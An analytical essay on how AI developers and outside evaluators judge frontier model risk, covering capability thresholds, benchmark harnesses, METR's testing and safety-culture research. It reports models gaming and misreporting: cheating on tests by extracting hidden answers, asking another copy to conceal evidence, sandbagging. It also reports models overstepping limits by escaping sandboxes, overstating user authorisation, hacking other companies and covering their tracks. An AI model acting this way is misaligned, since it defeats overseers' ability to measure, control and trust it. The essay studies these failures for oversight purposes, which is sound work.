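Anthropic compared the results for Opus 5.5 with those for Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be above the CB-1 threshold and below CB-2. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic thought ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore made the same judgement about Opus 5.5. It had admitted to "some uncertainty" about the earlier judgement, which also applies to the later one because that relies on the comparison.

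The last step is to apply the safeguards that go with the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Organisations whose biological research is hindered by these safeguards can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic also reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the public and gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

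Interpreting these results takes a good deal of judgement. In another test, Anthropic measured how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models do so well on it that it no longer separates them) and the campaign's targets were simulated people. These reasons are reasonable, but an evaluator could have given them before seeing the score, and a developer under commercial pressure will find them more persuasive when the score is inconvenient.

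A developer can change the threshold itself. Anthropic revised its definition of the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that the old wording covered models that would significantly help people trying to make such weapons, whereas the new wording covers only models that can functionally replace world-leading specialists. The new threshold is strictly harder to meet, because a model that saved a competent team two years of work would be a significant help but might not be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in a system card but a revision in the policy. A narrower threshold can be defended because "significantly help" is hard to test, and Anthropic does publish its old versions, so critics can compare them. But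 when a company changes a threshold it set for itself, it is asking readers to trust its reasons for the change as well as its test results.

In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz makes a different complaint about an earlier model. Anthropic had attributed some of the model's weaknesses to its habits of wasting effort on checking its own work and making tasks more elaborate than necessary. He suspects that a clever user could get round these habits, and safety depends on what such a user can elicit. If he is right, part of the weakness lay in how Anthropic ran the model. Skilled outsiders could settle the matter by spending a few weeks trying to get better results from the model.

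### Two harnesses for one model

Evaluators test a model inside a *harness*, the software that presents the task, carries out the model's actions, and determines what information it retains from one step to the next. Changing the harness can greatly change the results.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work.

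Those two figures are the best result in each harness, but they come from different reasoning settings. With reasoning at its maximum in both, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly 36 points. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter. A tester with only the Standard harness might have spent a great deal of money on more reasoning without coming close to that score.

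OpenAI had met the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at these games. The scores tripled after it turned on settings that retained the model's reasoning and compressed long histories. When Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet had made the same comparison itself. Astra may well be far better than Sol, but those two scores are not enough to tell by how much.

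ARC Prize now publishes scores with the Standard harness and with other harnesses, and it is right to publish both. The shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies, but the higher score is usually more relevant to safety because criminals can use any harness they like.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous capabilities, and its results don't show that every bioweapons score is a third too low. They do show how incentives can affect which scores a developer questions. OpenAI looked for a better set-up because a low score on a famous benchmark was embarrassing. A developer does not have the same reason to question a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, since a higher one could bring expensive safeguards or delay a release.

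### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

After testers choose a harness and run the model, they still have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) had serious trouble with this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test for Sol as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A simplified form of the curve is σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the human time, β is how steeply the chance falls, and σ is the function from the earlier model of ability and difficulty. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the time horizon.

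Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same test harness. In one task, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
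| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None stated |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, for the same model doing the same tasks. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The estimates differ so much because few tasks are near the top of the range. Scoring those few differently moves the curve a long way, and there are no tasks longer than about a day to constrain it. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

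None of these ways of scoring a cheating attempt seems obviously correct. Counting it as a failure is sensible if the question is how much honest work the model can do, but a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a task it avoided. In a test of hacking, however, breaking into the marking system would be rather good evidence of the capability being tested. METR also suspects that its own prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating.

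METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The judgement may well be right, but METR had to rely partly on evidence from the developer because its own measurement had failed.

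### What outside evaluators can establish

OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access in that case. METR received the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed none of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

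The terms were tighter for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to investigate whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it. METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's system card accurately reports that external testing was consistent with the company's own judgement about AI research. That agreement has some value, but it does not extend to chemical or biological weapons.

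Even limited access can produce strong evidence when a model succeeds. The AI Security Institute watched Mythos Preview carry out attacks on test networks, so nobody needs to trust Anthropic to accept that the model could do it. An external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. When a model fails, the evidence depends much more on the developer, because the testers may have had the wrong version, too little time, or no knowledge of a setting that would have changed the result. Outside tests are therefore good at showing a minimum level of capability. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold needs to show an upper limit, which means convincing people that competent testers tried hard to get the model to succeed and failed.

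Testers are also unlikely to see rare behaviour. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. An outsider who examined 500 comparable completions would have had at most about a 5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing one. Anthropic found these cases because it could monitor its own staff's use of the model on an enormous scale, and outsiders learned of them because it chose to publish them.

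Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure when a model can recognise a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representations of being evaluated. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look slightly safer than it was. Running this experiment requires access to the inside of the network, which a tester who can only send prompts and read replies doesn't have.

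A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of this in Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so finding no sandbagging is less reassuring than it would be for a model less able to hide it.

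METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat openly, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds this partly reassuring, because OpenAI caught the behaviour and told METR about it. It credits OpenAI with monitoring internal use extensively, and with not training the model to make its written reasoning look better, which might have taught it to hide its intentions. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test could not settle whether it had, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

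OpenAI has since announced an improvement of this kind. At Astra's launch, it described a new test, informed by the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. The fall is too large to be luck, but it is less clear how close to zero the true rate is, even on this test. A model that strayed 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record over 100 runs. Because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and trained the model, readers have to take its word that Astra learned general restraint and not just how to behave in situations like the test.

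### Evidence about the developer

Company policies have begun to reflect this dependence. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause and introduced periodic Risk Reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these appear every three to six months and cover threat models, evidence, safeguards, and reviews of the company's past decisions. The policy has changed several times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a section on how the company will select external reviewers and what access they will have.

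Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 relies on much more than test scores. Its argument about misalignment (tendencies in a model that its developer did not intend) has eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that harm from misalignment the company already knows about would probably be mitigated. This second claim depends on how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models, isolates the models during training, and reviews the code they write. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

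Evidence of this sort can change a developer's risk assessment. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations.

Engineers in other dangerous industries call an argument of this type a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain in this way why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The main attraction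 is that the burden of proof falls on the developer. A careless developer can pass a test by not looking for problems, but a safety case has to give positive reasons for confidence, and any reader can challenge the weakest one.

Each time a model crosses a capability threshold, the case for its safety depends more on the developer. For CB-2, Anthropic can argue that Opus 5.5 is not able to replace rare experts, which is mainly a claim about the model. For CB-1, Anthropic treats the model as having the capability, so it has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using that capability. That depends on whether the classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) work, whether staff have switched them on, and whether anyone would notice if they hadn't.

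*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed an 11-month gap in which the company's bioweapon classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The contractors were not anonymous members of the public, which presumably limited the danger. But even perfect capability tests would not have revealed the gap, because the fault lay in the classifiers' coverage. The case also shows why companies are hard to compare, since Anthropic disclosed the failure itself and a developer that kept quiet about a similar one would look safer.

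OpenAI has moved in the same direction, partly because new laws require it. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it defines and manages the most serious risks. The new framework covers the models OpenAI releases and, in some cases, models it uses only internally. The concern with internal models is that they might circumvent oversight while in use within the company, so a test just before release would come too late.

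None of these documents removes the need to trust the company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change its policy at any time and concludes that its "central principle is trust". External review could reduce the trust required, provided reviewers can examine logs and interview staff as well as read the finished report. A reviewer who saw only the model could not have found out that the classifiers were off.

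## The case that the developer's safety practice is the main source of risk

The 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had little to do with how capable its models were. People who study industrial disasters find similar lapses behind many of them. Usually somebody saw a warning beforehand, but it either never reached the people in charge or did not persuade them, and they were often trying to meet a schedule. Anyone who applies this research to AI will care less about a model's test scores than about how the company responds when an engineer reports something odd. Engineers call the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger its *safety culture*.

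### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had known since 1981 that gas sometimes damaged the rings. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C) because cold rubber seals poorly. NASA's managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C).

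In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. She rejects the explanation, which many people had accepted, that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Whenever a ring came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable (for instance, that the second ring would hold if the first failed) and formally recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next flight by this looser standard. By 1985 they were accepting damage that would have alarmed them in 1981. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because each step looks reasonable to people who have already accepted the one before.

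Before the Challenger launch, NASA already had records linking O-ring damage to cold. When engineers debated the launch the night before, they compared temperatures mainly among flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also counted the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but on every colder launch. The most senior officials, who gave the final approval, did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

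An AI developer could slip in the same way. If its agents keep straying outside the limits of a test and nothing bad happens, staff may come to see this as normal behaviour. In a *New York Times* essay reprinted by DT Next, a founder of Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit that grades AI developers, accuses OpenAI of failing to respond adequately to three separate alarms about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Staff could have missed those alarms through overwork or confusion as easily as through habit, so the accusation does not establish that deviance had become normal there. Developers are certainly under production pressure. Fortune (2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, who thinks companies have an incentive to rush out products before their competitors do, "even if they have the best intentions".

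In Vaughan's account, the people at NASA worked hard and kept their paperwork in order, so an inspector who checked only for compliance would probably have passed them. Someone inspecting an AI developer could make the same mistake.

### Control, and organisations that rarely fail

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she describes a dangerous activity as a hierarchy in which operators control a machine, managers control the operators, and regulators control the company. People at each level send instructions down and need accurate information back. An accident happens when someone fails to give a necessary instruction, gives a harmful one, gives the right one at the wrong time or withdraws it too soon, usually because they misunderstand what is happening below them. This can happen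 without any part breaking. Investigators think NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines in mid-air, although every part had probably worked as its designers specified.

Applying the method to an AI company starts with a constraint, for instance that agents in a hacking test may attack only the authorised targets, and then asking who enforces it. Someone has to isolate the network. Someone also has to watch the agents and have the authority to stop them, and a manager has to give that person enough time to do it. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If they are right, Leveson would focus less on the engineer who left a safeguard off than on why nobody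 above that engineer noticed.

The systems' capabilities also matter here, because a developer's control depends on accurate reports, and a capable agent, unlike ordinary machinery, can falsify them. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* mentions a finding by the security firm Asymmetric Security that OpenAI's agents covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access to government websites. The better agents become at concealment, the more careful their developer has to be to know what is happening.

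In the 1980s a more hopeful group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that constantly do dangerous work but seldom have disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew general lessons from such studies in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They report that the staff treat small failures as signs of larger trouble, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank. In a well-known story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so officers diverted every plane in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

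All this research has a weakness in how it selects organisations. Investigators usually study organisations after a disaster, and the Berkeley group chose its organisations because they had avoided one. If investigators found ignored warnings before 90 per cent of disasters, but would also find them in 90 per cent of organisations that had no disaster, the warnings would not help us identify which organisations are in danger. Good figures for organisations without disasters are scarce, because nobody commissions an inquiry when nothing has gone wrong. Aircraft carriers also launch planes in much the same way thousands of times, whereas AI companies replace their main product every few months.

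Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside applied this literature to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They list four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races, rogue AI and organisational risks. They argue that an accident could cause a catastrophe even if nobody was racing or meant any harm. In 1979, for example, workers at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk failed to replace an air filter, and the anthrax that escaped killed at least 66 people. OpenAI had a much milder accident in 2019. Its researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a coding error reversed the effect of the ratings. While the researchers slept, the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that people had rated worst.

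Hendrycks and his co-authors want developers to have several independent layers of defence, so that a failure in one does not by itself cause an accident. They also want internal auditors, and evidence that a system is safe before work on it continues. They warn against "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety. Most of these sensible proposals come from industries whose engineers understood their machines better than AI developers understand their systems.

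### Accidents that good management does not prevent

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, doubted that any culture could make some technologies safe. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

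Perrow blames two features of such systems, complexity and tight coupling. A system is *complex*, in his sense, when its parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. It is *tightly coupled* when one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A technology with both features will eventually produce a serious accident even under good management, which Perrow calls a *normal accident*. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Managers also face a contradiction, because tight coupling requires strict central control, so that everyone does the right thing at once, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise.

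The high-reliability school replies that carriers manage both, by following a strict hierarchy in routine work and deferring to expertise when something goes wrong. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a string of near misses, though the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the high-reliability school. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The connected alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin had been wired wrongly, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them on the runway.

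Perrow's argument partly supports people who blame the technology. If he is right, replacing a careless AI developer with a careful one would reduce accidents without eliminating them. But the complexity and tight coupling he blames for accidents are not the same as capability. A highly capable model that answers one question at a time for a single reader is only loosely coupled to anything. More than a thousand agents exchanging messages at machine speed are much closer to the systems Perrow described, and the developer decided to run them together.

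*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies Perrow's label to the July attack. The label fits less well if OpenAI failed to act on three alarms, as Guidelight's founder alleges. Perrow later refused to count Challenger and the Bhopal chemical disaster as normal accidents, and blamed leaders who had not tried very hard. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power and restrict genetic research, whereas the foundation argues that society can reasonably accept accidents it learns from. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, after which Carnegie Mellon University set up a computer emergency response team. That is a fair reading of 1988, but the argument holds only if the accident is small enough to learn from. The learning was also slow. The team began with four part-time workers, and efforts to build a wider network continued until about 2005.

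### Pathogens and laboratories

Biologists have long graded microbes separately from the laboratories that handle them. The usual scheme sorts microbes into four risk groups by how ill they make people, how easily they spread and whether doctors can treat the illness. Baker's yeast is in group 1 and the Ebola virus is in group 4. Laboratories have four biosafety levels. Staff work on an open bench at level 1, and at level 4 they wear suits with their own air supply or handle the organism inside sealed cabinets. Anthropic loosely modelled its early "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels.

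In the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) objects that people had come to equate pathogen risk groups with laboratory biosafety levels, assuming, for example, that a group 3 pathogen needed a level 3 laboratory. It says the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence, so it asks each laboratory to assess its own risks. A severe disease with no treatment makes the consequences of an accident worse, and poorly trained staff make an accident more likely, so two laboratories with the same organism may need different precautions. WHO also attributes most laboratory injuries and infections to human error, poor technique and misuse of equipment.

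In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, Lynn Klotz analysed two sets of incident reports from American high-containment laboratories and calculated that human error caused 67 per cent of potential exposures to pathogens in one set and 79 per cent in the other. Leveson would object that investigators often stop at "human error" when badly designed equipment or an impossible workload may have made the error likely. But equipment and workload are also part of how people run a laboratory. In 2004, an outbreak of SARS in Beijing made nine people ill and killed one of them. Investigators traced it to virus that researchers had moved from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one, believing they had killed it.

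Klotz's figures also imply a limit to what good practice could achieve. If laboratory workers stopped making mistakes, these incidents would fall by a factor of three to five (1/(1 − 0.67) ≈ 3 and 1/(1 − 0.79) ≈ 5). Spilling Ebola is worse than spilling yeast by far more than that. The severity of an incident therefore depends mostly on the organism, although the staff largely determine how often incidents happen.

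AI developers are in a harder position than microbiologists, who usually know which organism they are handling and don't have to worry that it will plan an escape. Developers may run a system before they know what it can do, and the system may look for ways around their safeguards.

### Testimony from inside OpenAI

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major releases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main complaint, that OpenAI relies on trial and error. The company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson thinks that this method "guarantees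 periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. In a passage Mowshowitz reproduces on thezvi, Robinson recalls that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. This is better evidence than his general impression that the company is overconfident, because OpenAI could easily refute it if it were false. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, calls the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He adds that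 practices that worked for 2025's models can no longer prevent serious incidents.

OpenAI replies, in a statement quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that in September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, so this is good evidence that OpenAI is willing to hold models back. It also fits Robinson's description of a company that finds its problems after it has created them.

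The current and former employees Mowshowitz quotes disagree about whether trial and error was ever a mistake. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" calls it a massive success, and argues that if AI has become too dangerous for the method, the company will have learned this by using it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, regrets helping to spread the idea. He accepts that some things can be learned only from experience, but he objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up releases without speeding up learning.

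Some readers distrust departing employees altogether. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes one who wants everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how much they cashed in. Robinson has acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he says the decision to speak was his alone. These points bear on his motives, but they are a poor reason to doubt a factual claim about whom the company hires.

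In the same week, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who it said had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work". Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him orally, without details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. OpenAI says in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking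 out", but it has not explained exactly what the three did.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company with valuable and sometimes dangerous secrets has good reason to punish leaks, and Korbak himself wrote in September that he was very happy to be allowed to criticise OpenAI. But the effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. They have seen a colleague who dealt with outside investigators lose his job without a written reason, and some of them will probably be more reluctant to talk to investigators themselves.

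Anthropic attracts similar complaints. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's technical staff have a much greater sense of responsibility than those elsewhere, but that even they underestimate the problem. He bases this view largely on conversations.

### How a developer gets a grade

Some organisations try to score developers' safety practices rather than rely on impressions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts. Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before its release and whether employees feel they can safely report concerns. The institute's staff gather company documents, test results, news reports and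 answers to a 35-question survey, and sort them by indicator. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then reads this evidence. Each expert gives the companies letter grades in the domains they know about, and can weight the indicators within a domain as they choose. The institute converts the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0), averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains.

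| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C- | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

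Letter grades make small differences look larger. A C+ requires a score of 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02, so its decline from its C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) may be slight. The six domains count equally, so a company can offset weak plans for controlling very advanced AI by publishing a lot of information.

Some indicators also measure whether a company agrees with the graders. A company earns credit for answering the institute's survey, and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral, the French company that came last, makes open-weight models and did not answer the survey. It told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify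 what companies tell it, that it has difficulty distinguishing a secretive company from an unsafe one, and that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture, which is the same complaint Robinson makes.

Guidelight AI Standards has also assessed the leading companies' safety practices, and its founder's essay reports that the highest grade was a C-plus. That matches the Future of Life Institute's top grade, but the agreement is less convincing because both organisations rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

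Nobody appears to have shown that such grades predict incidents, and events in the summer of 2026 gave reason to doubt that they do. The institute published its index on 7 July with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. Within weeks, the public learned that models from both companies had escaped internal tests and hacked other companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

The grades may still be informative, because both companies have unusually capable models, which can do things during a test that a weaker model could not, and both publish a good deal about their failures. Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents a year and reports 8 of them, while a careless one has 30 and reports 3. In the public record, the careful developer looks nearly three times as dangerous. Guidelight's founder points out that Anthropic and Meta noticed their own agents' hacking only after OpenAI's became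 public, so other incidents may have gone unreported. A proper test of the grades would compare incident rates among models of similar capability, under rules that required every company to look for incidents and report them.

### The same carelessness with a weak system

People who think capability is the main source of risk reply that carelessness with a weak system does little harm. In 2019, OpenAI researchers mistakenly reversed their model's ratings and left it training overnight, and by morning it was producing obscene text. Someone who made the same mistake today, while training a model that can break into other companies' computers, might cause much more harm without being any more careless.

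The complaints about OpenAI fit this reply rather well. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment, left in May 2024 with much the same criticism of its safety culture that Robinson makes now. No swarm of OpenAI agents is known to have attacked another company that year. The culture may have deteriorated since, but a simpler explanation is that the systems of 2024 were not capable of such an attack. Robinson's remark that failures grow as systems become more capable also supports this explanation.

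Safety practice still matters when greater capability raises the risk. Suppose an accident has probability *p* and does an amount of harm *h*, so the expected harm is *p* × *h*. Capability raises *h*, and it may also raise *p*, because more capable agents find more ways to escape their controls and hide them better. Good practice mostly lowers *p*. If a new model makes accidents 100 times worse and better practice makes them five times rarer, expected harm rises twentyfold instead of a hundredfold. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how much practice can lower *p* for AI. Once a model exists, though, practice is what its developer can still improve.

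Robinson does not think good practice is enough either. He wants the discipline of an airport, but he also wants new science before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. On *The Ezra Klein Show* he said of alignment that "we don't know how". Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for superintelligence. Careful staff cannot apply knowledge that nobody has, although a company with a good enough safety culture would presumably stop building until that knowledge existed.

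## The case that risk depends on the power and setting a system is given

A developer that does not know how to make a system safe can still decide what to connect it to, and so can the people who buy it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these decisions matter more than the model's properties. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is mainly about people who misuse AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) extends their argument to systems that act against their makers' intentions.

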